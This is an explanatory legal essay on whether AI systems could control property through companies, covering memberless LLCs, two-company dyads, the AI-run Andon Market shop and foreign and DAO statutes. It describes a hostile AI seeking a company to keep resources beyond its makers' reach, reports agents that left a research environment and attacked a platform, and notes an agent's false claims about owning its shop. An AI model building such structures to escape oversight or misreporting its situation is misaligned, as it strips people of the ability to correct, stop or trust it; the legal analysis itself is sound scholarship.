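# How an AI system could hold property through companies, and what stands in the way

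## What a company gives to whoever controls it

An artificial intelligence (AI) system cannot own property. The law treats it as a thing, and whatever it earns or buys belongs to someone else. A company can own land, machines and money because the state that registered it recognises it as a person, but someone has to make its decisions. Over roughly the last decade, legal scholars, most of them American, have asked whether an AI system could hold property in practice by controlling a company, and whether that company would need any human involvement. These questions stayed mostly theoretical until AI agents (AI systems that take actions, such as sending emails and making payments) began to run small shops.

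### Legal personality

Companies have legal personality, and AI systems do not. A legal person can own property, make contracts, and sue and be sued in its own name. Human beings have this status from birth. Organisations get it under a statute, in most places by filing a short form and paying a fee. The law professor Shawn Bayern, in *Autonomous Organizations*, adds that a legal person can hire others and work as someone's agent. His definition leaves out constitutional questions, such as whether a company has a right to free speech. On his account, anything to which the law can assign a single right, duty or power is a legal person, and different persons may hold different sets of them, so a company can own a warehouse although it cannot marry or vote.

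Partnerships in classical English common law show the value of legal personhood because they lacked it. Bayern, in *Business Law Beyond Business*, compares a partnership to a friendship, since the word described a relationship between people rather than a separate party. A partnership could not own a workshop, so the partners held it for one another. Anyone with a claim had to sue all the partners. Partnerships could not act in their own name until the 1900s.

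A company owns its land and delivery van, leases its shop and employs its staff in its own name, so these arrangements stay in force when the people behind it sell their stakes, quarrel or die. Whoever takes over the company's decisions also gains the use of everything it owns, and nobody has to sign a new deed.

Most types of company also give their owners limited liability. If a company owes $1 million and has $50,000, its creditors share the $50,000, and the owners lose what they put in but keep their own homes and savings. But owners must repay loans they personally guarantee, people remain liable for wrongs they commit themselves, and a court may hold owners liable for the company's debts if they have abused its separate status, for instance by paying personal expenses from its account. If an AI system runs the company, people harmed by the business can usually collect only from the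 business.

### The vocabulary of the LLC

Most of the argument about AI holding property through companies concerns the limited liability company (LLC), a flexible American form. In a traditional corporation, the shareholders elect a board of directors, and the board appoints the people who sign contracts for the company. An LLC doesn't need this structure. Its owners, called members, adopt a private contract, the operating agreement, that sets out who makes decisions, who gets the profits and how people join or leave. The members may run the business themselves or appoint a manager, who need not own any of it. Delaware, which has nearly 2.3 million registered businesses, has gone furthest in endorsing this flexibility. Its LLC statute declares a policy of giving "the maximum effect to the principle of freedom of contract".

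Bayern thinks lawyers have underrated the effect of letting an operating agreement alone direct a company. Because the company can own property and file lawsuits, a contract can then in effect do both. As an illustration, he argues that a dog could control a legal entity if the operating agreement specified conditions that the dog could trigger.

American states also generally require an LLC to keep a registered agent, a person or firm with an address in the state that accepts lawsuits and official letters on the company's behalf. Commercial firms do this for thousands of companies, for a modest annual fee. A registered agent does not own or run the company and may know almost nothing about it, so the address on the public file may be only that of an office that forwards mail.

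A shell company has no real business of its own and exists to hold assets or pass money along. Many shells have ordinary purposes, such as keeping the debts of one building separate from those of another. They are also a common way to hide who owns what, so the law distinguishes legal owners from beneficial owners. If Anna owns a company that owns a flat, the company is the flat's legal owner because its name is on the deed. Anna is the beneficial owner, the human being who ultimately owns or controls the flat, whatever name is on the documents. If Anna pays Boris to appear as the company's owner and do as she tells him, Boris is her nominee. Bayern, who is generally relaxed about flexible companies, concedes that they can hide ownership and suggests that lawmakers might track human nominees more directly in public records.

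A beneficial owner is by definition a human being, so an AI system in complete control of a company would not be its beneficial owner. An official who asked who the beneficial owner was would get either the name of a human with little say in the business or no name at all.

### How the law treats AI systems now

Bayern guesses that if a hundred lawyers were asked whether a robot can buy a house, probably all of them would say no. He agrees that they would be formally right, because nobody can put the title in a robot's name and the robot cannot enter the purchase contract on its own. He adds in a footnote that American offices do not check birth certificates when they record deeds, so a robot's purchase might go unnoticed. Even if recorded, however, a deed to a buyer who does not exist in law generally transfers nothing, and the defect would surface as soon as someone contested the purchase.

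Software routinely produces legal effects. When a program reads an electricity meter and issues a bill, the customer owes the money to the utility, not to the program. The company using the software is likewise responsible for its mistakes. In 2024 Air Canada told a tribunal in British Columbia that it was not liable for bad advice about bereavement fares that its website's chatbot had given a passenger. The tribunal took the airline to be suggesting that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions, rejected that idea and ordered Air Canada to pay.

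A much larger case is now open in California. The California Attorney General's Office says that in July 2026 hundreds of AI agents running on experimental versions of OpenAI's models attacked Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models, over the public internet for more than two days. The agents should have stayed inside OpenAI's research environment. Attorney General Rob Bonta announced an investigation in September and later subpoenaed OpenAI. The subpoena is not a finding of fault, but he could not have served the agents instead, because they have no legal existence apart from the people and firms that run them.

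A rule of attribution needs a legal person to attribute acts to, and a company is one. The acts are therefore the company's even when an AI system makes all of its decisions. Whether a court can also find a human to question, fine or jail depends on who is behind the company.

### Who stands behind an AI-run company

An AI-run company is a legal entity whose business decisions an AI system makes, whoever the named owner is. In the simplest arrangement, which fits within existing law, a human owner, or a firm that humans own, lets an AI system run the business. The owner takes the profits, can overrule the system or switch it off, and must ensure that the company obeys court orders.

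In another arrangement, a human nominee owns the company on paper but follows instructions from an AI system. The nominee signs the forms and shows a passport to the bank. The nominee may know that an AI system is in charge, or may believe that the emails come from a human client. The company still legally belongs to the nominee, who could sell its assets or close it down, so the AI system keeps control only as long as the nominee cooperates.

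A company may also have no human owner. Bayern argues that American law already permits this through a memberless LLC, which has no owners and is governed only by its operating agreement, and that this agreement can make a program's decisions binding on the company. Other scholars dispute whether this arrangement would survive in practice.

These arrangements are less distinct than the descriptions suggest. An owner who delegates everything to an AI system and stops reading the reports is becoming an owner only on paper, and no filing records the change.

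### Andon Market

Humans own Andon Market, a gift shop in San Francisco's Cow Hollow district, but they let an AI system run it. Andon Labs, a startup that tests how AI agents behave in real businesses, opened the shop on 10 April 2026. According to The Star's *What happens when AI runs a store in San Francisco?* (2026), a reprint of a New York Times report, the founders Lukas Petersson and Axel Backlund signed a three-year lease at $7,500 a month and put $100,000 in a bank account. They gave a debit card to Luna, an agent that runs on Anthropic's model Claude Sonnet 4.6, and told it to turn a profit. Luna chose the stock, prices and opening hours, found painters, advertised for staff and interviewed them by phone.

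Andon Labs took the lease on Andon Market, although the shop's website advertises it as the city's first AI-owned retail store, above a message in Luna's name that includes the words "I own this store". blooloop's *Andon Market* reported the lease from the startup's launch post, and Petersson acknowledged it to USA Today in a remark that Moneywise's *‘It feels dystopian’* repeats: "We did have to sign the lease". Andon Labs is also the formal employer of everyone who works in the shop, and it guarantees their pay.

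It is less clear who owns the bank account, because The Star does not name its holder. It most likely belongs to Andon Labs too. Blooloop describes Luna's card as a corporate one, and in *On Running a Real Business*, a post on Andon Market's site, Luna lists the account among the tools it has access to, which suggests that someone else owns it.

Luna is the source for the name of the shop's owner. In Sherwood News' *We interviewed the CEO of Andon Market*, the agent first claimed to "own and operate" the shop and later described it as "fully owned by Andon Labs Inc." Luna is unreliable. It once explained to NBC News why it had picked a particular brand of tea, then emailed to admit that the shop sold no tea. But its second answer about ownership agrees with the lease and the payroll. There is no sign of a separate company for the shop, so Luna runs a business inside Andon Labs, not a company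 of its own.

Andon Labs therefore bears the liabilities. Rent over the three years comes to $270,000, far more than Luna's budget, and the shop lost $13,000 in its first two weeks or so. If the money runs out, the landlord will seek the rent from Andon Labs, the tenant. A customer with a broken mug or an employee with unpaid wages also has a claim against Andon Labs. If the staff formed a union, American labour law would place the duty to bargain on Andon Labs as their employer, although Luna told Sherwood News that the staff would bargain with Luna, as "the owner and operator". The founders' own savings are probably safe unless they gave the landlord a personal guarantee, which landlords often want from young companies.

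Luna's actual control is less clear than its legal position. *Anthropic’s office launched an AI-run vending machine* (Lichtenberg, 2026) reports that Petersson told Fortune editor Kristin Stoller that AI agents now run real businesses without a single human decision-maker. By Luna's account, it orders goods and changes the staff schedule without prior approval, but takes large expenses and changes to policy or opening hours to people at Andon Labs whom it calls its board. Some of its authority is real. When two doctors tried to buy something in June, Luna was offline, and the employee at the counter could not take their money because no one had authorised the sale.

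The clearest test so far came in August, when the shop dismissed a worker who had turned up late for 17 of 23 shifts. The Next Web's *The AI store manager fired its first human* (2026) reports that Luna had written an attendance policy months earlier and then lost track of it. Andon Labs told Luna to search its memory for the policy and judge whether the worker was still a good fit. Luna recommended dismissal, and humans at Andon Labs reviewed the recommendation and carried it out. The human owner had delegated management but was still paying attention. Andon Labs does not expect this to last. In its launch post, it promised that no one's livelihood depends on an AI's judgement alone, but added "For now" and predicted that humans will eventually be unable to stay in the loop.

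### Why a hostile AI might want a company

Luna doesn't need to own its shop, because its owners want it to run the place. The hostile AI that people worry about would pursue aims its makers never intended and resist their attempts to stop it, so it would need resources they could not take away. A cryptocurrency wallet would provide some of these. Anyone with the wallet's secret key can move the coins without giving a name, so software can control money without any legal status. A company could also own a building, sign a lease that a court would enforce, employ a technician and sue a supplier who took the coins and delivered nothing, none of which a wallet can do. It would usually need a bank account, though, and the bank would ask who is behind it. The legal scholar Lynn LoPucki has warned that companies with no human in control would prosper first in crime and terrorism. Bayern finds such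 fears overdone and remarks that a malicious AI is unlikely to take over the world by buying houses. He is probably right about houses, but the legal capacities that would let software buy one would also let it lease a data centre.

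## Putting software in control of a company with no members

In *Of Bitcoins, Independently Wealthy Software, and the Zero-Member LLC*, Bayern (2014) built his case for the memberless LLC on the fact that Bitcoin lets a program receive and spend something of value without a bank account in any human's name. He imagined a network of vending machines whose software pays people in bitcoin to refill them and checks that they did the work. Such a program could grow rich, but it would still need a company to do what a cryptocurrency wallet cannot. In 1986 the legal theorist Meir Dan-Cohen had imagined a corporation that buys back all its own shares until it has no owner left. Bayern thought an LLC could reach the same state fairly easily.

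### Four steps

Bayern (2019), in *Are Autonomous Entities Possible?*, sets out the technique in four steps. A founder forms an ordinary LLC and becomes its only member. The founder adopts an operating agreement that requires the company to act as a particular program determines. The founder then transfers to the company the machines that the program runs on and any rights in the software. Finally, the founder withdraws, leaving the company with no members.

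Nobody disputes the first and third steps, since people form single-member LLCs every day and LLCs can own computers and software. In the second step of Bayern's technique, the operating agreement gives legal effect to the program's output. For example, if the program outputs an order for 500 cans of lemonade, the company has decided to buy 500 cans. The program does not have to be the company's agent, as a purchasing manager can be. The American Law Institute's 2006 restatement of agency law rules that out by treating a computer program as a tool of whoever uses it. Companies already use the technique on a small scale when an agreement sets an owner's pay by a formula that only software ever calculates. A court must be able to verify the output afterwards, but the program need not be intelligent. *Company Law and Autonomous Systems*, a 2017 paper by Bayern, Burri and colleagues, calls this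 the "algorithm-agreement equivalence principle" and tests it on German, Swiss and British companies as well.

Bayern's colleague Lauren Scholz has argued that a contract that defers to an algorithm may be too indefinite to enforce. Bayern replies that American courts enforce much vaguer contracts, and that the founder can make this one as precise as necessary. That seems right for a program with a narrow task. It is less certain for an agreement that leaves every future decision to a general-purpose AI model, because the parties may later disagree about which version of the model, or which of its outputs, the agreement refers to.

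The company would still need people to act for it. It could hire them, and their authority would come from the operating agreement. Bayern is most concerned about lawsuits, since a company that fails to answer one loses by default. The program would have to determine when to hire a lawyer, or the founder could retain one in advance with power only to defend the company.

The founder's withdrawal is the disputed step, because most LLC statutes have a rule about companies that run out of members.

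### The statutes

Each American state has its own LLC statute. More than twenty are based on the Revised Uniform Limited Liability Company Act, a model law drafted by the Uniform Law Commission. Under the uniform act, an LLC may have any lawful purpose, for profit or not, and has "perpetual duration". But it dissolves after "90 consecutive days during which the company has no members".

That rule stops Bayern's method only if the founder cannot opt out of it. Under the uniform act, "the operating agreement governs" the company's affairs, except for a list of rules that an agreement may not change. The list includes a court's power to dissolve the company at a member's request, for instance because its business is unlawful, but it does not include the 90-day rule. Bayern acknowledged in 2014 that this might be an oversight. That is unlikely, because the official comment to the Uniform Law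 Commission's 2013 revision describes all the grounds for dissolution, except those involving a court or a state office, as default rules that the operating agreement can replace. A founder in a state that follows the uniform act can therefore write into the operating agreement that the company does not dissolve for lack of members.

In New York, by contrast, an LLC dissolves "at any time there are no members" unless, within 180 days or another period set by the operating agreement, the last member's legal representative agrees to continue the company and to the admission of a new member. Section 18-801 of Delaware's LLC act is similar, but the default period is 90 days. Delaware also defines an LLC as a company "having 1 or more members" and allows a member to resign only as the agreement provides, so the founder would have to include a right to resign in the agreement. Bayern relies on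 Delaware's declared policy of freedom of contract, but that policy has to be read alongside these narrower provisions.

States differ on whether a company can exist without members. By Bayern's account, Virginia allows it from the outset and sets no default time limit. Nevada, according to FindLaw's *Nevada Revised Statutes § 86.151*, requires an LLC that has started business to "have one or more members" at all times, subject to an exception elsewhere in the statute.

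A founder can avoid a strict state's rule on members by forming the company in a permissive state. Under the internal affairs doctrine, American courts apply the law of the state of formation to a company's internal governance, wherever it does business. A memberless company from a permissive state would ordinarily have to register before doing business in Nevada, but registration would not subject it to Nevada's rule on members. Bayern concludes that the arrangement needs only one permissive state.

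### From formation to day 91

Suppose Clara forms an LLC on 5 January 2026 to rent out online storage. She signs the operating agreement the next day, and on 12 January she transfers two servers and the software to the company. On 1 March she withdraws. The first full day without a member is 2 March, the 90th is 30 May, and the 91st is 31 May.

If Clara chose a state with the unaltered uniform act and her agreement does not address having no members, the company has dissolved by day 91. It still exists, but it enters a stage called winding up, in which it can collect debts, sell its servers, pay its creditors, and sue or be sued. Bayern notes that winding up can take years and that people who are not members can carry it out, so a program might even direct it. But the purpose of winding up is to close the business, and a program that kept signing up customers would be acting outside that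 purpose.

If her agreement provides that the company continues without members, the same statute lets it continue past day 90. The program keeps renting out storage on 31 May, and no later date ends the arrangement.

In New York the default period would run until 28 August, so on day 91 a new member could still join in time to save the company. In *Autonomous Legal Entities are Already Possible Under American Law*, Bayern reads the New York provision as express permission for a company to exist without members for whatever period its agreement sets. On that reading, if Clara's agreement replaced the 180 days with 1,000 years, the program would still be in charge on day 91 and for centuries afterwards. A judge could also read the period as the time allowed for finding a new member, in which case 1,000 years would serve no purpose if nobody was looking for one. The second reading seems to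 fit the wording better, because the provision refers to the last member's "legal representative", which suits a member who has died or lost capacity and not one who left on purpose.

By default, the uniform act divides an LLC's distributions equally among its members and dissociated members (those who have left). As the only former member of a company with no current ones, Clara would be entitled to everything it paid out, including whatever remained after winding up. The agreement can change this, and Bayern considers that uncontroversial. If it does not, Clara would keep the right to the company's profits after giving up control, and a court could easily treat her as its owner.

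### Members who cannot interfere

A founder who doubts that a memberless company would survive could keep a human member. The Oxford piece raises the possibility of a single member who is barred by contract from changing the operating agreement. Since everyone accepts single-member LLCs, the rules about companies without members don't apply.

Bayern acknowledges that the arrangement is fragile without such a contract, because a sole member can normally rewrite the agreement at any time and take the company's gains. The uniform act offers some protection by allowing an agreement to require an outsider's approval for amendments. But if Clara breaks her promise, the company would have to sue her to enforce it, on the instructions of the program she is trying to remove. Under the uniform act, no agreement can take away a court's power to dissolve the company at her request if it is "not reasonably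 practicable" to carry on its business under the agreement.

Members can also die or go bankrupt. Under the uniform act, a member's death ends the membership, and if Clara was the only member, the 90 days begin. Bankruptcy can be a greater threat to the program's control. In 2003 a Colorado bankruptcy court allowed the trustee in Ashley Albright's case to take control of her single-member LLC and sell its land. If Clara went bankrupt, a contract between her and her company might not stop a trustee from doing the same.

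Bayern's more elaborate version has many members and makes it nearly impossible for them to act together. He imagines an LLC with 1,000 members, picked more or less at random and each paid a small sum to join, whose agreement requires 990 of them to approve any change. If 20 have promised in advance to vote no, at most 980 can vote yes, and the program stays in control. He thinks four supporters of the project who must act unanimously would work just as well. Some statutes let a court dissolve a company whose members are deadlocked, but courts rarely do so. A New York appellate court held in 2010 that a deadlock justifies dissolution only if the company cannot operate effectively under its agreement, and a company whose program keeps serving customers would be operating as intended under its agreement.

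The law seems more favorable to this arrangement than to a company with no members. But in practice, having many members is a weakness, because any of them could tell a court or a newspaper what they had been paid for.

### Two companies that own each other

A footnote in *The Implications of Modern Business–Entity Law for the Regulation of Autonomous Systems* (2017) outlines Bayern's other variant, which needs no human member. The founder forms two LLCs, A and B, with identical agreements that put the same program in charge. A then becomes a member of B, B becomes a member of A, and the founder withdraws from both. Each company now has one member, so the rules about memberless companies do not apply to either.

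*Algorithmic Entities* (LoPucki 2018) calls such a pair a dyad. LoPucki finds Bayern's claim that the uniform act and New York's statute permit memberless LLCs "questionable", but he thinks the dyad probably works under the LLC statutes of all or nearly all American jurisdictions, because a member can be another company. He wants to prevent companies that no human controls, so his agreement on this point is stronger evidence than a supporter's would be.

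The ownership of a dyad is easier to follow if a human keeps a small stake to begin with. Suppose that Clara holds 1% of A, B holds the other 99% of A, and A holds 100% of B. Let x be the share of A that ultimately belongs to Clara once all the holdings have been traced through. She holds 0.01 directly. The 99% that B holds belongs ultimately to whoever owns B. That is A, and Clara ultimately owns x of A. So

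x = 0.01 + 0.99x

Subtracting 0.99x from both sides leaves 0.01x = 0.01, so x = 1. Clara ultimately owns all of A, and through A she owns all of B.

Following a dividend shows why. If A pays out $100, Clara gets $1 and B gets $99. B passes its $99 to its only owner, A, which pays it out again, and Clara gets another 99 cents. After 69 rounds she has about $50, and if the companies keep going long enough, she ends up with almost all of the $100, because the money has no other way out of the loop. The size of her stake affects only how fast this happens. If she held a millionth of A, the equation would still give x = 1.

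Clara's votes do not grow in the same way. She has 1% of the votes in A and none in B. B has the other 99% of the votes in A and acts as the program directs. So Clara ultimately owns everything but can be outvoted on any decision.

Corporate law has a rule against this. Under the Model Business Corporation Act, which many states follow, and a similar provision in Delaware, a corporation generally cannot vote its shares in another corporation that controls it. If A and B were corporations, B could not vote its 99%, so Clara would hold the only votes with her 1% and would control both. Lawmakers adopted such rules because directors could otherwise use a subsidiary's votes to keep themselves in office. Bayern reports that LLC statutes typically have no equivalent. He adds that the companies in a dyad of LLCs would not need to vote in each other anyway, because the operating agreements already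 give the decisions to the program.

Without Clara's 1%, B holds all of A and A holds all of B. The equation becomes x = 0 + 1x, or x = x, which is true of every number, so Clara's share could be 0, a half or 1, and so could anybody else's. A dividend would pass back and forth between the two companies forever without reaching a human being. Tracing the shares therefore gives a definite answer for any human stake above zero, but no answer at zero.

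Withdrawing would not by itself reduce Clara's share to zero. Under the uniform act's default rule on distributions, she would share A's payments equally with its remaining member, B, and B's payments equally with A. Her ultimate share, x, would then solve x = 0.5 + 0.5x, which again gives 1. A founder who wanted to keep no share would have to give up their rights to distributions in both agreements.

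### Whether a court would accept it

The lawyer Matthew Scherer has made the most sustained criticism of the technique, in a series of blog posts and in an article, Scherer (2018), *Of Wild Beasts and Digital Analogues*. Part of his criticism relies on the wording of New York's LLC statute. The statute defines an LLC as "an unincorporated organization of one or more persons", and as Bayern reports the argument, Scherer infers that a company stops being an LLC when it loses its last member. Scherer also points out that the statute refers to a manager as "him or her", which he takes as a sign that the legislature expected human beings to have ultimate control.

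Bayern answers these points well. New York's definition applies only "unless the context otherwise requires", and another section of the statute deals with companies that have lost their last member. If the definition were decisive, a company would cease to exist when its only member died, and the 180 days would serve no purpose. He adds that courts have refused to let definitions override operative rules, and that the Uniform Law Commission has told its drafters since 1953 not to put substantive rules into definitions. The pronouns are no obstacle either, because companies have managed other companies in New York for decades. The same reasoning should answer the objection based on Delaware's phrase "1 or more members", since Delaware also has a separate provision for companies that have none.

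An argument from the purpose of the statutes is harder to answer. Legislators let a company go without members for a while because this happens in ordinary life. Bayern's 2014 example is a family company whose last surviving parent dies, after which the children have thirty days to decide whether to join. Another is the shelf company, which a law firm or agent forms in advance and keeps until a customer wants it. The uniform act's drafters debated shelf companies and deliberately made room for them. These examples do show, as Bayern argues, that memberless companies are not new to the law. But in each case a human being is expected to become a member, and Bayern acknowledges that a shelf company differs from one run by software. *Company Law and Autonomous Systems*, which he co-wrote, also grants that state LLC statutes "often do not permit or envision this particular type of independent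 entity".

Bayern's broader answer is that the overriding purpose of these statutes is to let people arrange their companies as they like, and that business law has often accepted structures that once looked improper. In 1938 a legal scholar wrote that anyone who read the incorporation statutes literally would struggle to find authority for a one-person corporation, a form that is now common. This precedent helps his case, but one-person corporations took decades to become settled law, and they always had a human owner for a court to deal with.

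The purpose argument is strong in New York and Delaware, where the statute's wording ties the company's survival to the admission of a new member. It is weaker in states that follow the uniform act, where the official comment confirms that parties may change the 90-day rule and no text requires a successor. It has little force against the dyad, which meets every requirement in the statute. To apply the argument there, a judge would have to hold that a member must ultimately lead back to a human being, which LLC statutes do not require.

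Scherer's remaining objection is that judges would reject the whole arrangement as absurd, whatever the text allows. Bayern replies with an example in which a robot's LLC buys a house for $350,000. Eight months later, when the house is worth $390,000, the neighbours find out about the arrangement and sue. He asks what a court could sensibly do, since it would be unjust to return the house to the seller, who has already been paid, or to confiscate it. He also doubts that the neighbours would have any legal claim, because nobody has wronged them.

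The story is persuasive about whether a judge would undo a finished sale, but much less so about the company's future. A judge could leave the sale alone, rule that the company had dissolved 90 days after its founder left, and order it to wind up by selling the house and paying its debts. People other than the neighbours could also raise the question. If the robot's company sued a builder for bad work, the builder's lawyer would have good reason to ask who had authorised the lawsuit. The ruling would also depend heavily on the facts. A judge would have little motive to interpret the law creatively in a case about a storage service that breaks even, but in a fraud case would be looking for a way to hold whoever set the company up liable.

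Bayern also argues that it would be hard to write a good rule against handing decisions to software, because software already sets pay and accepts orders in ordinary companies, and the rule would have to specify how many decisions are too many. He notes that Vermont has passed a statute for LLCs that blockchain software governs "in whole or in part". *Autonomous Corporate Personhood* (Reyes, 2021) found that several states had changed their company law to accommodate businesses that run entirely on computer code. Such laws make it difficult to call control by software absurd, but they give less support to a company with no members, because a legislature can welcome software as a manager and still want somebody to own the business.

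The argument from definitions fails and the one from indefiniteness is weak, but the argument from purpose could well defeat a permanently memberless LLC in New York or Delaware. Bayern's approach is more likely to hold up in a state that has adopted the uniform act, and the dyad is more likely still, although a judge faced with troubling facts might find a way to reject either.

### No ruling and no known example

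No court appears to have decided the question. Bayern's 2019 essay is the fullest defence of the technique, but it discusses only hypothetical challenges to a software-run LLC. The cases it cites concern related matters, such as deadlocked members and the powers of dissolved corporations. The essay also names no memberless company that software controls, although Bayern says that memberless companies are widely used for more limited purposes. An AI agent manages Andon Market, a gift shop in San Francisco, but the shop operates inside a company that humans own.

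The closest thing to an experiment is a corporation that LoPucki formed. Bayern had thought corporations unsuitable because they need a board of human directors. *Do AIs Dream of Electric Boards?*, an article in the Northwestern University Law Review, likewise describes current law as requiring human managers in corporations while allowing companies to manage other kinds of firm. LoPucki noticed that Delaware's corporation statute requires a board "except as may be otherwise provided" in the statute or in the corporation's own certificate. He formed BA 230 Corporation with a certificate that abolished the board and put BA 230 LLC in charge, and Delaware's Secretary of State granted the charter. He argues from this that two corporations could manage each other, with one owning all the shares of the other and issuing none itself. The filing shows that the registry accepted the document, but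 an office that processes filings in bulk does not normally rule on whether a novel structure is valid, and no court has tested this one. The company also had a human behind it, LoPucki himself.

Somebody may already have set up a memberless LLC or a dyad for a program to run. An LLC's operating agreement is private. Under the uniform act, the founder files only a short certificate with details such as the company's name, address and registered agent, and the last member's withdrawal need not appear on it. Outsiders would probably learn of the arrangement only through a lawsuit, or if a bank or buyer insisted on seeing the agreement.

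## Company forms in other countries and moving a company between them

The memberless LLC depends on loose American LLC statutes. Company law in most other countries is stricter and usually has two rules that hinder a program: a company must have an owner, and a human being must hold some office in it. But a company formed under lenient rules elsewhere can often do business in a strict country.

### Germany, Switzerland and Britain

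Germany's counterpart of the LLC is the GmbH, which dates from 1892. Since 1980 one person has been able to form a GmbH alone. Nobody can form one without an owner, but a GmbH can lose its only owner later, for instance when the owner dies and leaves the shares to the company itself. German lawyers have argued about this "no-man GmbH" since 1915, when Max Hachenburg maintained that it could last indefinitely. Others thought that any act that left a company without owners must be void. Bayern and colleagues, who surveyed the law as of 2017, report that most scholars take a middle view, that the company continues to exist only for a transitional period before its dissolution.

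One objection to a permanent no-man GmbH is that it has nobody to make its decisions. Bayern and colleagues answer that software could make them. However, the GmbH statute allows only human beings to be directors, and the German Constitutional Court upheld a similar rule in 2016. Bayern and colleagues conclude that a human would have to stay on to supervise the program. They also write that a GmbH's sole owner must be human, which is wrong, since German corporate groups consist largely of GmbHs that other companies own. LoPucki gets this right, and also cites a German rule that makes owners compensate the company if they deliberately or through gross negligence let someone who may not be a director manage it. The rule refers to a person, so a court would have to extend it to cover a program.

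Swiss law blocks ownerless companies more firmly. A corporation may not vote its own shares, so if it owned all of them, nobody could vote at the annual meeting. The same reasoning rules out two corporations that wholly own each other. Every Swiss corporation and LLC also needs at least one human director or managing officer, who may let software run the business. A director who properly delegates to human managers is liable only for carelessness in choosing, instructing and supervising them, but Bayern and colleagues doubt that Swiss courts would extend this protection to a director who delegates to software. That director might then be liable for the program's decisions as if they were the director's own.

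A Swiss foundation has no owners. It is a fund of assets that a founder dedicates to a purpose, and it may run a business. Using a program to maintain a public archive would probably be a permissible purpose, but a foundation that existed only to keep a program running might fail because it would benefit nobody. A foundation needs at least three human trustees, and a public authority supervises it permanently. It therefore solves the ownership problem but is subject to more human oversight than an ordinary company.

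A British company must have at least one human director. In 2015 Parliament voted to stop companies from serving as directors, although the ban had not taken effect when Bayern and colleagues wrote. They see more promise in the limited liability partnership (LLP), which has no directors. An LLP needs two members, which may both be companies. The members set its internal rules by private agreement, so they could agree that the LLP will act as a program determines. They would still have to approve the accounts, and if they are British companies, each must have a human director.

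In a more speculative version, both members leave at the same moment. British law does not automatically end an LLP that has no members. Its rule making a member personally liable for carrying on alone for more than six months would not apply, because no member would remain. The LLP would probably not last long, though, because a creditor could ask a court to wind it up, and the registrar could eventually strike it off for failing to file accounts, which only members can approve.

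### How much of LoPucki's claim survives

LoPucki makes a much broader claim in the abstract of his article, that algorithms can lawfully have exclusive control of American LLCs and of "a large majority of the entity forms in most countries". To test this claim outside the United States, he examined the common company types in eight jurisdictions and reported on the type most favorable to control by software in each.

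| Company type | May two of them own each other? | Humans the law requires |
|---|---|---|
| Cayman Islands LLC | Yes | None |
| Ras Al Khaimah offshore company (United Arab Emirates) | Doubtful | None |
| British company | No | One director |
| Chinese LLC | Yes | One director and one supervisor |
| German GmbH | Yes | One director |
| Japanese LLC | Yes | One representative, if a company manages it |
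| Indian LLP | Yes | Two designated partners |
| Swiss LLC | No | One managing officer |

All eight require an owner, which can be another company. But only the Cayman Islands and Ras Al Khaimah types need no human at all, and both places sell companies mainly to foreigners. Because LoPucki chose the most hospitable type in each jurisdiction, the survey cannot show that software could control most company types in any jurisdiction. The body of his article more modestly concludes that software could control at least one type in most jurisdictions, sometimes only through hired humans or several linked companies.

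LoPucki treats most of the required humans as a formality. An Indian LLP's designated partners, for example, file documents and pay penalties, and the owners can replace them. This fairly describes what many such people do. But he also writes that shareholders break the law almost everywhere if they dictate to directors, who must act in what they believe to be the company's interests. Where that is the law, a program's control of a company through an obedient director would be neither exclusive nor, strictly speaking, lawful. The GmbH is an exception, because its owners may give its directors binding instructions. The directors must still refuse unlawful ones, so even there the program's control would not be exclusive.

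The claim is better supported in the United States. Delaware's registry accepted LoPucki's BA 230 Corporation, which has no board. He named no director in its tax report for 2016, and Delaware still listed the company as in good standing in August 2017. The Model Business Corporation Act also lets shareholders abolish the board by agreement, and the only shareholder may be another company.

Some countries also require a director to live locally. Singapore requires every company to have at least one director who ordinarily resides there, which gives its courts someone in the country to act against. Japan dropped a similar requirement in 2015.

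### Laws for organisations that run on blockchain software

A few governments have written company law for organisations run by software, mostly with cryptocurrency projects in mind. A blockchain is a ledger that many computers keep identical copies of. A smart contract is a program on a blockchain that carries out an agreement automatically, for example by releasing a payment once enough people have voted for it. A decentralised autonomous organisation (DAO) holds its money and makes its decisions through smart contracts, usually with human members who vote using digital tokens.

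Wyoming passed the best-known of these laws in 2021. The original text, in the Wyoming Legislature's *Article 1*, required at least one member but let founders declare their DAO "algorithmically managed". In 2022, the Wyoming Legislature's *Senate File No. SF0068* abolished that category and added two grounds for dissolving a DAO, that all its members have withdrawn or that it is "no longer under the control of at least one (1) natural person". Any interested party can take the matter to court, and the court must order dissolution if it finds either ground proven.

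The human-control rule is still in the 2026 code (Counsel Stack, *Wyoming Statutes § 17-31-114*), and the state's dissolution form has a box for it (Wyoming Secretary of State, *Statement of Intent to Dissolve*). The members manage the DAO either alone or together with smart contracts, and it must be possible to modify every smart contract the DAO uses (Counsel Stack, *Wyoming Statutes § 17-31-109*). A program could therefore set prices and pay suppliers as long as a human remained in control. The 2022 act did not define control, so a court might have to decide whether someone who could rewrite the program but never looks at it is in control.

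The rule is also easy to avoid. LexDAO (2022), an association of lawyers and engineers who set up such organisations, told Wyoming's legislators that the best practice for profit-making DAOs was to ignore the DAO law and use an ordinary LLC. An LLC's operating agreement could defer to smart contracts, and the founders had less to disclose. LexDAO also opposed the requirement that smart contracts be modifiable, because many projects use unchangeable code for security. The legislature kept the requirement, which applies only to founders who choose the special DAO form.

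Other places have followed Wyoming's lead with variations. Tennessee lets an LLC register as a decentralised organisation and manage itself by smart contract. At least one member must sign the founding document, but Tennessee's code generally counts companies as persons, so the signature rule alone does not guarantee a human owner. Utah created a separate type of entity in 2023, drawing on a model law by COALA, an international group of lawyers and technologists. The model law calls for open-source code, a public blockchain address and at least one member at all times. A 2022 act in the Marshall Islands lets DAOs register as LLCs and, like Wyoming's original law, provides for management by algorithm.

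Newer laws give large groups of token holders a legal identity as nonprofit associations, which is of little use to an AI system that would hold property through an entity with no members. In 2024 Wyoming created the decentralised unincorporated nonprofit association, which needs at least 100 members. Under amendments in force since 1 July 2026, an association that falls below 100 automatically becomes an ordinary nonprofit association unless its own rules provide otherwise, according to the Wyoming Legislative Service Office's *Unincorporated nonprofit associations-amendments*. The newsletter Wyde reports that Alabama and West Virginia adopted similar laws in 2026.

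### How a company travels

The law of the place where a company is formed generally governs its internal affairs wherever it operates. American courts apply this rule, called the internal affairs doctrine, to companies from abroad as well as those from other states. In 1987 the Delaware Supreme Court let a Delaware subsidiary vote its shares in its Panamanian parent because Panama's law governed the parent, although Delaware's statute would have forbidden the vote. LoPucki stresses the rule's importance, because the law where a company is formed determines who may form it, what they must disclose and how far humans must take part in running it.

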